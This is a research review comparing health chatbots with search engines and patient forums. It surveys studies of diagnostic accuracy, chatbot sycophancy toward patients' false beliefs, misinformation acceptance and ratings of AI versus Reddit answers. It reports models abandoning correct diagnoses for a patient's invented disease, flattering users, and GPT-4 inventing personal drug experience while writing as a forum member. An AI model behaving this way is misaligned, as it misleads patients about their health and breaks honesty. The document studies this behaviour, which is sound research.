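Search engines look worse when researchers compare answers without involving users. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2025), in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, used 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. They collected the top 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and used GPT-3 to classify each relevant passage as answering yes, no or neither. They put the same questions to seven language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

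The search results gave the right answer 50% to 70% of the time and the models about 80%. But most of the search engines' failures were pages that didn't answer the question. Of the pages that did, 80% to 90% were right. A person would skip the pages without an answer, so the team also simulated two kinds of searcher. A "lazy" one accepted the first clear answer, and a "diligent" one took a majority vote of three. The lazy searcher looked at about two results and the diligent one at about five, but the diligent one made no fewer wrong decisions. Both generally did worse than the models.

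The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the question was put. On one set of 50 questions, ChatGPT scored 76% with the bare question and 90% with an introduction that pointed it towards expert sources, which few patients would think to add. GPT-4 scored only 68% on another set even with that introduction. Search engines also did badly on the questions that every model got wrong. In the most recent set, only 4% of the top ten results for those questions gave the right answer, compared with 60% for all questions. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also gave the models passages from Google to read before answering. Accuracy was nearly perfect when all the passages were right but dropped sharply when they were all wrong, so a chatbot that searches the web can repeat errors it finds there.

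These results can be reconciled with the Oxford trial because the tasks differed. A question like "Does this drug treat croup?" has no details for the user to leave out, and the answer is yes or no. Someone with stomach pain has to decide what to mention and then choose between several possible explanations. For questions about a known illness or drug, including many that people ask in patient groups, chatbots may therefore have an advantage over searching, but nobody tested that here with actual users.

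### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real symptoms since the Oxford trial. A Google team randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four pressed users for more information and produced lists of possible diagnoses that were 27.6% more accurate on average. In 517 cases where a participant had reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's list was more likely to include it than lists by clinicians who read the same conversation but couldn't ask their own questions (odds ratio 2.56).

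This suggests that a chatbot that interviews users can recover much of what they leave out. But Breda and colleagues had no control group that used its usual sources, and they scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses, not what the person concluded from it. In the Oxford study, participants were often shown the right answer and still didn't choose it.

A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a study by Huazhong University of Science and Technology with 6,360 participants and 48 short cases. Participants made a first guess, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The search group could not use chatbots. The trial finished in July 2025, but its registration includes no results. The team excludes search users who finish in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finish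 in under six, which could favour DeepSeek because it probably removes a larger share of the careless users from the DeepSeek group.

Some of the old problems seem to persist. *CARE-Bench* (2026) prints a reply from ChatGPT-5.5 to a vague description of symptoms. The reply mixes self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so the reader has to work out which applies. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, rather than a trip to an emergency department, for more than half of emergencies. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

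None of these studies compares people using a 2026 model with people using their usual sources, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Newer chatbots ask for missing information more often, as Pu and colleagues found with GPT-5.3, which should help. It is less clear that more medical knowledge in a chatbot would help people choose between its suggestions.

### Adding a peer forum to the trial

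A trial that relied on control participants choosing a forum by themselves would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct dispositions from 43% to 48%, researchers need about 1,550 answers per group. If only 2% of the control group used a forum, that group would have to give about 77,500 answers to yield 1,550 from forum users. It makes more sense to assign people to a forum, and to recruit people who already have the illness and might use one.

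It would be wrong to have participants post their scenarios on a real forum without telling the members. Volunteers would spend time comforting people who don't exist, perhaps while real questions went unanswered, and the false cases would stay in the archive for later patients to find. It also wouldn't work for long, because with 600 answers spread over ten scenarios, each scenario would appear 60 times and members would notice.

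Researchers could instead set up a private forum and recruit experienced patients who know that the cases are invented, which avoids deceiving anyone. But these patients may answer faster and more carefully than usual because they know researchers are watching, and a small panel may not include anyone who has had an uncommon side effect.

A trial could also use existing forum threads. Kopka and colleagues showed participants prepared answers instead of letting them talk to ChatGPT, and forum threads would suit the same method. One group would read a real patient's question and the replies to it, another would put the question to a chatbot, and a third would search the web. Doctors would agree on the right disposition beforehand. The team would need the writers' permission, since quoted posts are easy to trace, and would need threads too recent to be in the chatbot's training data. It would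 also have to include unanswered questions, or the trial would overstate how well the forum works.

Waiting time is hard to reproduce in a session that lasts a few minutes. Researchers could show each thread as it stood after an hour and again after a day. Let r be the share of questions with a reply by then, a the share of people who choose correctly after reading replies, and b the share who choose correctly unaided. Then:

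share who choose correctly = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose that 50% of people make the right decision when the forum has answered their question (a) and 40% do when it hasn't (b). These values are invented. If the forum has answered 40% of questions after an hour, 44% of people would decide correctly at that point. If it has answered 90% after a day, 49% would. The one-day figure is the fair one for someone with nausea from methotrexate, who can wait that long, but someone with a brain bleed can't wait even an hour.

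The most informative design would use patients' own questions. After screening out anyone who might need urgent care, researchers could assign people to take their next question about their illness to a forum, a chatbot or a search engine. Breda and colleagues asked their participants two weeks later about any diagnosis they had received, and a similar survey could ask what people did and how it turned out. Over two weeks at home, many people would also consult other sources, so the survey would have to ask about every source they used. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which hospitals randomised real patients to use a chatbot or not before seeing a specialist, but it measured outcomes such as the length of the consultation, not the quality of advice.

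## Whether chatbots or peers more readily confirm a mistaken belief

People in the Oxford trial worked on invented cases, so they had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but real patients often have one. The woman with arthritis may already believe that methotrexate is poisoning her when she asks about it, and a chatbot or a forum could agree with her. Researchers have run more than a million simulated conversations to measure how often chatbots go along with false medical beliefs, but there is much less evidence about patient groups.

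### Adding a false belief to a fixed case

A chatbot that agrees with a false claim may be sycophantic, or it may not know the answer. To tell these apart, researchers keep the medical facts the same, add a user's false belief and count how often the answer changes to match it. The change has no medical justification if the user supplies no new symptoms or test results.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, applied this method to nine models and 1,391 cases. Some cases came from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the rest from a harder collection of case reports. The team rewrote each case in the first person, and the model under test ranked its five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played the patient and argued for a belief in three further messages, without adding clinical information.

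Some of these simulated patients believed they had a close alternative to the right diagnosis. Others blamed an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ or a disease that doesn't exist. They also argued in different ways. One anxious patient cited forums and Reddit, another couldn't face the diagnosis, another reported that other chatbots disagreed, and another claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing.

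In one case, a 60-year-old man who has worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years has been short of breath for about a year, and his chest X-ray shows scarring. The correct diagnosis is silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, ranked silicosis first with the top confidence rating of 5. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", a name the researchers had made up. Gemma then ranked Vorliera syndrome first with a rating of 4 and lowered silicosis to 3. After he pleaded again, Vorliera syndrome rose to 5 and silicosis fell to 2, and the ratings stayed there when he cited a cousin who agreed with him.

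Gemma's list gave hypersensitivity pneumonitis, a real lung disease, in brackets after the invented name, so Gemma may have treated the name as a synonym. But the man still got the wrong diagnosis, and someone in his position might go back to the dust that had made him ill if he believed it.

Across all nine models, the patient's belief became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% of those where it was a close alternative. The overall figure excludes beliefs about unrelated organs, because a model doesn't list an organ as a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT, had much lower rates. They adopted a close alternative in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively. Claude never adopted an invented disease and Luna did so 2.8% of the time, compared with 50.0% for Gemma. The 23.2% average is therefore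 a poor guide to what most people would get from a chatbot today.

How the patient argued also made a large difference. Models adopted the belief in 43.0% of conversations with patients who claimed a rare disease, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three kinds of patient. Manoranjan and colleagues connect this to the Seattle man with leukaemia who refused treatment because he believed he had a rare complication. His AI had cited a study to support that belief. His son asked two doctors who had written the study, and both contradicted the AI, but the man didn't relent until it was too late.

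### When the patient only expresses doubt

Counting how often a model adopts the patient's belief misses conversations where it switches to a diagnosis the patient didn't suggest. Manoranjan and colleagues added two more kinds of patient, one who accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, and one who said something didn't feel right but named no alternative. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model's leading diagnosis had changed by the end.

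| Model | Practical questions | Vague doubt | A close but wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9 | 48.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6 | 48.2 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2 | 63.3 | 41.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7 | 40.5 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 76.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5 | 78.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2 | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

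Eight of the nine models changed their diagnosis more often after vague doubt than after a specific wrong suggestion. When a model's first answer is right, asking "Are you sure?" may therefore be riskier than suggesting a diagnosis of one's own.

Sycophancy doesn't explain all of these changes. Mistral-7B changed its diagnosis in about 60% of conversations even when the patient accepted it. Subtracting the "practical questions" column from the last column removes the changes that would have happened anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna looks clearly worse than Claude Sonnet 5 before the subtraction, but both are between 21 and 22 percentage points after it.

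On the exam-style cases, Claude kept 79.4% of its correct diagnoses when the patient argued for a close alternative, and Luna kept 70.0%. In many of the cases where a model dropped the correct diagnosis, it didn't adopt the patient's belief either. Across all the models, 19.5% of conversations ended with some other condition ranked first.

Patients are sometimes correct, so changing an answer can be the right response. A chatbot that never changed its answer would have a perfect sycophancy score but would be useless to someone whose illness it had missed. Every model except Mistral-7B adopted true beliefs more often than false ones, though Gemma and the smaller Llama model adopted them less than five points more often than a close but wrong diagnosis.

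Few real patients would type "reticulonodular infiltrate", as the man with silicosis does in these conversations. Given vaguer information, a chatbot might accept a mistaken belief more readily, or it might ask for more details. The team also switched off the models' optional reasoning modes and measured agreement by comparing disease names, so a closely related condition can be counted as the patient's belief.

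### Why another study found a much lower rate

In 1.2 million trials, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026, *Why LLMs Give In*) found that models gave in only 6.99% of the time after a user challenged a correct answer, and 2.53% of the time when the user's first message contained a false claim.

The study used 500 questions from a collection based on US National Institutes of Health websites. For each question, one model wrote a plausible false claim and a physician checked it. The user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and cited no source, one fake source or several. In half the trials, the tested model's instructions included the verified answer.

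| | Manoranjan and colleagues | Ping and colleagues, after a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose a patient | Answer a factual question |
| First answers that were correct | 20–60% on exam cases, 5–28% on case reports | 90% |
| Conversations included | All | Only those with a correct first answer |
| Challenges from the user | Three | One |
| Verified answer supplied | Never | In half the trials |
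| Models | Nine, two of them closed | Five, all open |
| Moved to the false belief | 23.2% | 6.99% |

The difference in starting accuracy probably matters most. A model that has already got the diagnosis wrong, or rates two diseases as almost equally likely, has weaker grounds for rejecting the patient's suggestion. Manoranjan and colleagues found that every model was less likely to give up a diagnosis it had rated 5 than one it had rated lower. (The case reports also have very specific reference diagnoses, so some answers marked wrong were only less precise.)

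The number of challenges probably matters less. For eight of the nine models in the diagnosis study, at least 70% of the changes came after the patient's first message. Supplying the verified answer made surprisingly little difference to the rate after a challenge, which was 6.3% with it and 7.8% without. The patient who claimed a rare disease accounts for more of the gap. Leaving that patient out would lower the 23.2% to about 17%. No model appears in both studies, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the models. In Ping and colleagues' study alone, the models' rates after a challenge ranged from 0.41% to 14.12%.

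The results for laypeople are the most relevant to patients. Models gave in to 5.05% of challenges from these users, who introduced their claim with "I read online that", and to 9.01% from users who said they were physicians. The subject of the question mattered even more. Across both kinds of conversation, models gave in on 3.3% of questions about treatment but 16.6% of those about how common a disease is or who is at risk. The woman with arthritis would therefore have a fairly good chance of getting an accurate answer about turmeric, if open models are representative.

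Fake evidence had opposite effects depending on when the user presented it. When the claim came with the question, citing several fake sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%. Citing them in a later challenge lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. Two of the models wrote out their reasoning, and more of it dealt with the user's claim and evidence when these came later. That may explain the difference, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

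It isn't settled whether a later challenge is more dangerous than a false claim in the opening message. Ping and colleagues point out that an earlier study, SycEval, used the same collection of questions and found the reverse. GPT-OSS-120B, one of their five models, also graded every answer, including its own, and had the lowest rate after a challenge. But its grades agreed well with those of human raters (kappa 0.866), so bias in its own favour is unlikely to explain much of the result.

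### Misinformation in the text itself

Researchers already knew that a model can have the right information and still write something false. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to illogical requests for misinformation, using 550 common drugs that each have a brand name and a generic name. A request might, for example, ask the model to warn people off a brand-name drug and recommend its generic version as the safe alternative, even though both contain the same medicine. The models didn't reliably refuse these requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the flaw. The models tested are now old, but Gemma did something similar when it ranked silicosis first and then dropped it.

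Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, studied a related weakness in early 2026 by giving 20 models texts containing false medical claims and asking whether the claims were correct. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted the misinformation in 31.7% of 158,000 neutrally worded prompts. They accepted it in 46.1% of prompts based on hospital discharge notes and 8.9% of those based on social media.

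Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that chatbots distrust the way people write on Reddit, describing the "exact same claim" in casual and clinical language. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the claims themselves differed. The Reddit items were common health myths collected from the site, while the discharge notes were real ones with a single made-up recommendation added, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. Many people have debunked the common myths online, but nobody had written about a false line in one patient's notes. If the hospital's account is right, writing style may explain only part of the chatbots' greater distrust of the Reddit items.

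The team also added arguments to the claims. Saying that a claim was popular lowered acceptance to 11.9%. According to Science-Based Medicine, saying that a senior doctor endorsed it raised acceptance slightly, to 35%. A patient who tells a chatbot that everyone on the forum recommends turmeric may therefore get a more sceptical answer than one who quotes a clinic letter.

Most of these prompts didn't include a patient who wanted the claim to be true, and the models could only accept or reject it, so the results are better evidence about whether a chatbot would repeat a forum's mistake than about whether it would flatter the person asking. The models varied widely. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted about 64%.

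### A human comparison for personal advice

None of these medical studies measured how often people would have agreed with the same false claims. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did compare chatbots with people, but on personal questions. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and measured how often a reply endorsed what the user had done or was considering.

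In one example, someone had left their rubbish in a park that had no bins. Fortune (2026) quotes an upvoted reply from a human Reddit user, who explained that the park has no bins because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home.

| Prompts | Humans endorsed | Chatbots endorsed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 general advice questions | 39% | About 87% | 48 points |
| 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
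| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | – | 47% | – |

The paper reports that chatbots affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and most news reports repeat this. Read literally, the figure is a relative increase, measured as a percentage of the human rate. For general advice, the increase is 48%. If humans endorse 39% of actions, a 48% relative increase brings the rate to about 58% (39% × 1.48), while an increase of 48 percentage points would bring it to 87%.

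The 49% figure is probably a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The Decoder reads the paper's chart as putting every model between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* says the 49% covers the general questions and the Reddit posts together, which fits the 49.5 average of the separate figures, 48 and 51. A relative increase is also impossible on the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. Chatbots therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did on general questions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* said the models affirmed posters "48 percent more than humans", which probably led readers to picture a much smaller gap.

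The 87% applies only to replies that took a clear side. For the typical model, 885 of the 3,027 general questions counted towards the rate. Reddit's rate is zero because the team included only posts where the community had ruled against the poster, so a chatbot could only match the human consensus or do worse. Individual commenters may well have taken the poster's side. Cheng and colleagues report that the result held up with other human judgements as the baseline, but the general advice questions are still the fairer test.

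They also had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, were less willing to make amends, and rated the model's replies as better. According to Stanford, participants found both kinds of model equally objective, which suggests that they couldn't tell when one was flattering them.

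In another experiment, 801 people read replies written by a model, but the team told some of them that a person had written the replies. Sycophantic replies affected people's judgement about equally under either label, and people trusted the replies more when they thought a human had written them. If this carries over to health, a forum member who tells the woman to trust her instincts and stop methotrexate could do at least as much harm as a chatbot that writes the same thing. The comparison would then depend on how often each source gives such replies.

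### What patient groups do with a mistaken post

The human rate in this study may not apply to patient groups. People post on r/AmITheAsshole to have strangers judge them, and members expect to be blunt. People join patient groups partly to support one another, and many have had doctors who didn't believe them, so they may be less willing to tell a frightened newcomer that she is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that patient groups leave mistaken beliefs in place or add to them. Some replies on the heart failure forums could have been harmful. Members of the peer-led mental health group that Bizzotto studied left about two-thirds of mistaken opening posts uncorrected.

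That two-thirds isn't comparable to the 5.05% of laypeople's challenges that models gave in to, because a mistake that nobody corrects isn't necessarily one that somebody endorses. Members may have offered sympathy, answered a different part of the question or corrected the mistake further down the thread, where the coders didn't look. A chatbot nearly always replies, so it has more chances both to correct a belief and to confirm it. Current chatbots probably correct more mistaken opening posts than that peer-led group did, but whether they also confirm more of them is unknown.

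The two sources are also likely to confirm different beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with the user, while a forum tends to support what its members believe, which may be the opposite. Someone who gives up methotrexate for turmeric will probably meet an objection on a general arthritis forum, but members of a group devoted to turmeric may congratulate her. The glaucoma groups that favoured cannabis against medical advice are a real example of a shared mistake. A forum may be the safer place to ask about a belief that most of its members reject, but a chatbot is probably safer for a belief that unites the group.

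Choosing a group weakens that protection. Someone who dislikes the answer on one forum can look for another where people agree with her. With a chatbot she doesn't have to leave, because it may change its answer after one more message saying that the answer doesn't feel right.

### Testing both sources on the same beliefs

None of the studies described here presented the same false medical beliefs to both patients and chatbots. Raters' sycophancy scores for Reddit and GPT advice come closer to that comparison, but they don't measure how many false beliefs each source confirmed.

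A fairly cheap test could start with existing threads. Doctors would read only the opening posts and pick those that contain a false belief, such as "methotrexate is a poison that stays in your body for ever". Choosing the posts before anyone looks at the replies avoids the problem with the Reddit posts in Cheng and colleagues' study, where the selection fixed the human rate at zero. Researchers would then give the same posts to several chatbots. Graders who didn't know each reply's source would record whether it confirmed the belief, contradicted it or left it alone. The posts would have to be recent and include unanswered ones, as in the trial design that uses existing threads.

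This would show which source confirms more mistaken beliefs, but not how much of that is sycophancy. For that, researchers also need a neutral version of each question, such as "How long does methotrexate stay in the body?" Then:

sycophancy = share who confirm the belief when the user states it − share who give the same false answer when the user doesn't

Suppose, with invented figures, that forum members confirm a false belief 20% of the time when the poster states it, and give the same wrong answer 15% of the time when the poster doesn't. For a chatbot, the figures are 12% and 2%. Stating the belief raises the chatbot's error rate by 10 points and the forum's by 5, so the chatbot is twice as sycophantic, but it still confirms fewer false beliefs. A developer who wants to fix the chatbot needs to know the 10-point increase, while a patient deciding where to ask has more use for the 12%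 and 20% rates.

Forum members would notice if both versions of a question were posted, so this part needs a recruited panel of experienced patients, like the one suggested for trials. Each patient would see only one version, chosen at random. Some of the beliefs should be true, because otherwise a source that contradicted everybody would score best. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 15%, researchers need about 690 answers from each source, and more if many of the answers concern the same belief.

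Researchers running the panel study would also have to decide how to treat threads with several replies. If each of five replies independently has a 20% chance of contradicting the false belief, about 67% of threads will contain at least one contradiction. But if only one reply objects, the poster may pay more attention to the other four. The researchers should therefore also ask a separate group of patients to read either the whole thread or the chatbot's answer and report what they now believe.

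## Studies that rate chatbot and peer answers to the same questions

Several teams have given chatbots questions from forums and graded the chatbots' answers alongside members' replies. The chatbots usually score higher, but most of these studies graded warmth, detail and organisation, and only a few checked whether the advice was right.

### Accuracy and safety

The most direct test of accuracy comes from dermatology. Aflatooni, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Quality of Patient Guidance on Dermatologic Care*, chose 20 questions from Reddit communities for eczema, acne, psoriasis and four other skin conditions. They put each question to GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, and took the most upvoted comment from the Reddit thread. Two of the paper's authors, a dermatologist and a trainee dermatologist, scored each answer from 1 to 5.

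| | ChatGPT's average score | Top comment's average score | Kappa for ChatGPT | Kappa for top comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.63 | 2.60 | 0.426 | 0.200 |
| Appropriateness | 4.55 | 2.58 | 0.571 | 0.255 |
| Safety | 4.88 | 2.80 | 0.655 | 0.385 |
| Specificity | 4.25 | 3.80 | 0.313 | −0.024 |

The first three gaps are large, and chance is very unlikely to explain them (P < 0.001 for each). The gap in specificity could be due to chance.

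The two raters often disagreed about the Reddit comments. The confidence interval for their kappa on accuracy runs from −0.09 to 0.49, so their agreement may have been no better than chance. But both must have scored ChatGPT higher for accuracy on average. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, so ChatGPT's average of 4.63 means that each rater gave it at least 4.25 on average, while the Reddit comments' average of 2.60 means that neither rater gave them more than 4.2 on average. The low kappa still makes it hard to tell which comments were inaccurate, or how many.

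One person had eczema on the upper lip so dry that they could barely move their mouth, and creams hadn't helped. The top commenter said they had success putting a lot of petroleum jelly on the skin and on a tissue, then leaving the tissue in place overnight so the jelly didn't rub off. ChatGPT gave seven numbered tips, including a thick layer of petroleum jelly, a humidifier and drinking plenty of water. It suggested seeing a dermatologist about prescription creams if nothing else worked.

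Both answers recommended the same basic treatment. Only the Reddit user explained how to keep it on all night, using a tissue, and only ChatGPT mentioned prescriptions. A doctor would probably prefer ChatGPT's answer because it's more complete, but someone who has already tried several creams might find the tissue tip more useful.

The safety scores are hard to interpret because a comment could have scored low on "safety consideration" either for being dangerous or for not mentioning any precautions. The 2.80 therefore can't serve as a harm rate in the net-effect formula. Aflatooni and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 300 posts on Reddit dermatology forums, in which top comments averaged 2.33 out of 5 for their potential to mislead or endanger. This below-midpoint score suggests that the typical top comment isn't very dangerous.

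Mittal, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder*, looked for five myths about opioid addiction in replies from Reddit users and from an LLM, and found all five more widespread in the human replies. Replies that promoted a myth also tended to sound trustworthy and authoritative, so a frightened reader may not have noticed anything wrong. This is good evidence in the chatbot's favour on a subject with well-known myths, but it is less informative about questions such as how long nausea from methotrexate lasts, where there may be no popular myth for community members to repeat.

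### Warmth, detail and experience

Ni and colleagues compared four sets of answers to 85 questions from ALZConnected, a forum for people who look after someone with dementia. Other carers had posted the first set, four physicians wrote the second, and GPT-4 wrote the third. The fourth came from CareGPT, a version of GPT-4. Before answering, it retrieved the four posts most similar to the question, along with their comments, from an archive of more than 50,000 forum posts and 300,000 comments.

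Software scored the answers on 28 measures, from sentence length to politeness. Another model, Llama 3.3, rated politeness, emotional support and how much useful information each answer contained. On a sample of 15 questions, its ratings correlated closely with those of human coders (0.81 to 0.86).

For emotional support, ChatGPT scored 0.88 out of 1, CareGPT 0.85 and peers about 0.60. For information, both chatbots scored over 0.92, about the same as the physicians (0.93) and well above peers (0.69). The chatbots' answers were about 150 words longer than the average peer comment. Physicians wrote the shortest answers, which mostly dealt with assessments, referrals and safety.

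Peers told more stories than the chatbots, said more about when things had happened and covered more subjects. One carer had found that high door locks were the only way to get any sleep. Others asked whether the poster had power of attorney over the patient's money, or warned that guardianship is expensive and suggested directories of specialist lawyers. The chatbots mostly gave general caregiving advice.

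None of the 28 measures assessed factual accuracy. The closest was how similar an answer's meaning was to that of the physician's answer. Chatbots scored 0.64 to 0.67 on this measure, and peers scored 0.44. The tip about door locks would score poorly if the physician had recommended a memory assessment, even if the locks worked well.

The largest comparison, *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and De Choudhury, 2025), covers mental health. It compared GPT-4-Turbo's replies to 24,114 posts from 55 Reddit communities with 138,758 replies from members. By automated measures, GPT-4-Turbo's replies contained 62% more emotional support and 20% more informational support. They also used words like "I" and "me" 70% less often and were much more similar to one another. Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B showed similar patterns. The researchers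 didn't check whether either the AI or the member replies were accurate.

They also read 50 of the posts with their replies. When people asked about a drug, the chatbot listed its benefits and side effects, while members spoke for or against it based on their own experience. One member said the antidepressant Lexapro hadn't worked, and another said it had stopped their hot flushes. Members also asked follow-up questions, which the chatbot didn't. GPT-4-Turbo congratulated someone on controlling their face-picking, but the person had written about digging ingrown hairs out of their legs.

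The two studies reached opposite results on which source is easier to read. Saha and colleagues used a formula based on the length of words and sentences, and found that the chatbot's replies required about 11 years of schooling and members' replies about 7. Ni and colleagues used a formula that penalises unfamiliar words, and found peers' comments harder to read. Carers write "DH" for "dear husband" and "MCF" for "memory care facility", which regular members understand but newcomers may not.

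### Why other carers' posts barely changed CareGPT

CareGPT could draw on thousands of carers' stories, but its answers were almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's on Ni and colleagues' measures. Poor searching doesn't explain this, because two people who checked the posts CareGPT retrieved for 15 questions judged 83% of them relevant. They could see the influence of 82% of the posts in the answers, for example in suggestions about adult day care.

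More likely, retrieval gives a model new material without changing how it has learned to write. CareGPT also can't truthfully retell a carer's story as its own, so it tends to turn a story about one husband into general advice about husbands. The instructions probably made this worse, because the team told both models and the physicians to imagine themselves in their office with the carer, which encourages a doctor's manner. Peers got no instructions. Ni and colleagues suggest that a clearer role and examples of the desired style might work better.

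Further training seems to have a bigger effect than retrieval, at least on what a model recommends. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on replies based on Reddit mental health threads. The share of recommendations that matched advice the community had given on similar posts rose from 30% to 47% for Qwen 3-4B and from 32% to 50% for Gemma-4-E4B, but only from 46% to 48% for a model already trained on medical text.

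Even the best result left half of the recommendations unmatched. The models were trained on GPT-4.1's summaries of each thread rather than members' own words, so they may reproduce members' advice better than the way members expressed it. The training also made the models suggest more practical steps and fewer ways to soothe distress, which may not be what a frightened person wants.

### When a chatbot writes as a forum member

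A model can sound like a peer when asked, but it may do so by making things up. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write replies to 17,341 posts from five Reddit communities about recovery from opioid use. They then used Llama-3 to judge whether each reply followed a list of community norms, which they drew from the communities' written rules, a comparison of popular and unpopular comments, and 61 research articles.

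| Norm | GPT-4 replies that followed it |
|---|---|
| Respect people's anonymity | 94.4% |
| Avoid overwhelming people with information | 85.2% |
| Acknowledge and normalise people's struggles | 75.0% |
| Avoid prescriptive guidance, such as unsolicited advice on doses | 65.0% |
| Give the kind of support the person wants | 60.0% |
| Share lived experience | 30.0% |
| Cite sources | 5.1% |

Following the norm of sharing lived experience is a problem for GPT-4 because it has never taken a drug. One of its replies was written as if by someone who had come off Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction. Another described starting on too high a dose, with advice to try a lower one. A reader who believed that story might follow the advice because it seemed to come from personal experience.

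The 30% figure is probably too high, since Llama-3 sometimes counted phrases like "I completely understand your frustration" as lived experience. GPT-4 also had instructions to write a reply suited to the forum, which may have made it more likely to pose as a member. In the mental health study, where the model received only the post, it tended to say that as an AI it had no personal experience. The invented stories are therefore mainly a concern when people paste AI replies into a forum, and less so when someone knowingly asks a chatbot.

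Clinical experts who read 50 of the replies also found sycophancy. When someone wanted to stop their medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 called the wish "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. The experts thought GPT-4 should have gently asked why.

Mittal and colleagues didn't measure how often human members follow the same norms. Communities may well have rules against advice on doses because members keep giving it, so the rate at which GPT-4 replies broke this norm, 35%, could be higher or lower than the human rate.

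### Chatbots against the best comments

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots against stronger peer answers, but on a non-clinical topic. They used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community where people ask for help with habits and motivation, and left out posts about crises or self-harm. For each post, they compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the thread's top-voted comment and another at the 90th percentile for votes.

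The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, fitness coaching and counselling. Each rated the answers to two posts, and the team didn't mention AI until the ratings were finished.

Raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above both Reddit comments. The gap widened when they had to imagine someone following the advice for several months. The two chatbots did about equally well overall, and GPT-4o's small lead on long-term benefit could be due to chance. GPT-4o also got slightly better ratings than the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy.

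Raters scored sycophancy as how far a reply seemed "more focused on pleasing the individual than offering objective guidance". GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o. The paper contradicts itself on how the chatbots compared with Reddit users. It says in one place that the chatbots were better on all six qualities and in another that they scored higher on all six, but a higher sycophancy score is worse.

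These are also only impressions, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues seemed unable to spot flattery. Most people who post on r/getdisciplined already know they need to change, so a flattering answer is less likely to reinforce a mistaken belief in them than in a patient who is sure that methotrexate is poisoning her.

### One comment in place of a thread

The next table shows what each team used as the human answer and who judged it.

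| Study | Human answer | Judges | Accuracy scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aflatooni and colleagues | The top-voted comment | Two dermatology doctors | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | The average score of all comments in a thread | Software, including an LLM | No |
| Saha and colleagues | Each reply separately | Software | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | The top-voted comment and a 90th-percentile one | 161 people in advice-giving jobs | No |

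Unlike Cole and colleagues, none of these teams had anyone judge a whole thread. In the mental health data, members wrote nearly six replies per post. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot mentions an important warning 70% of the time and any one member mentions it 30% of the time. If five members reply independently, 83% of threads will contain the warning, so the chatbot is more likely to give it than a single member but less likely than the whole thread.

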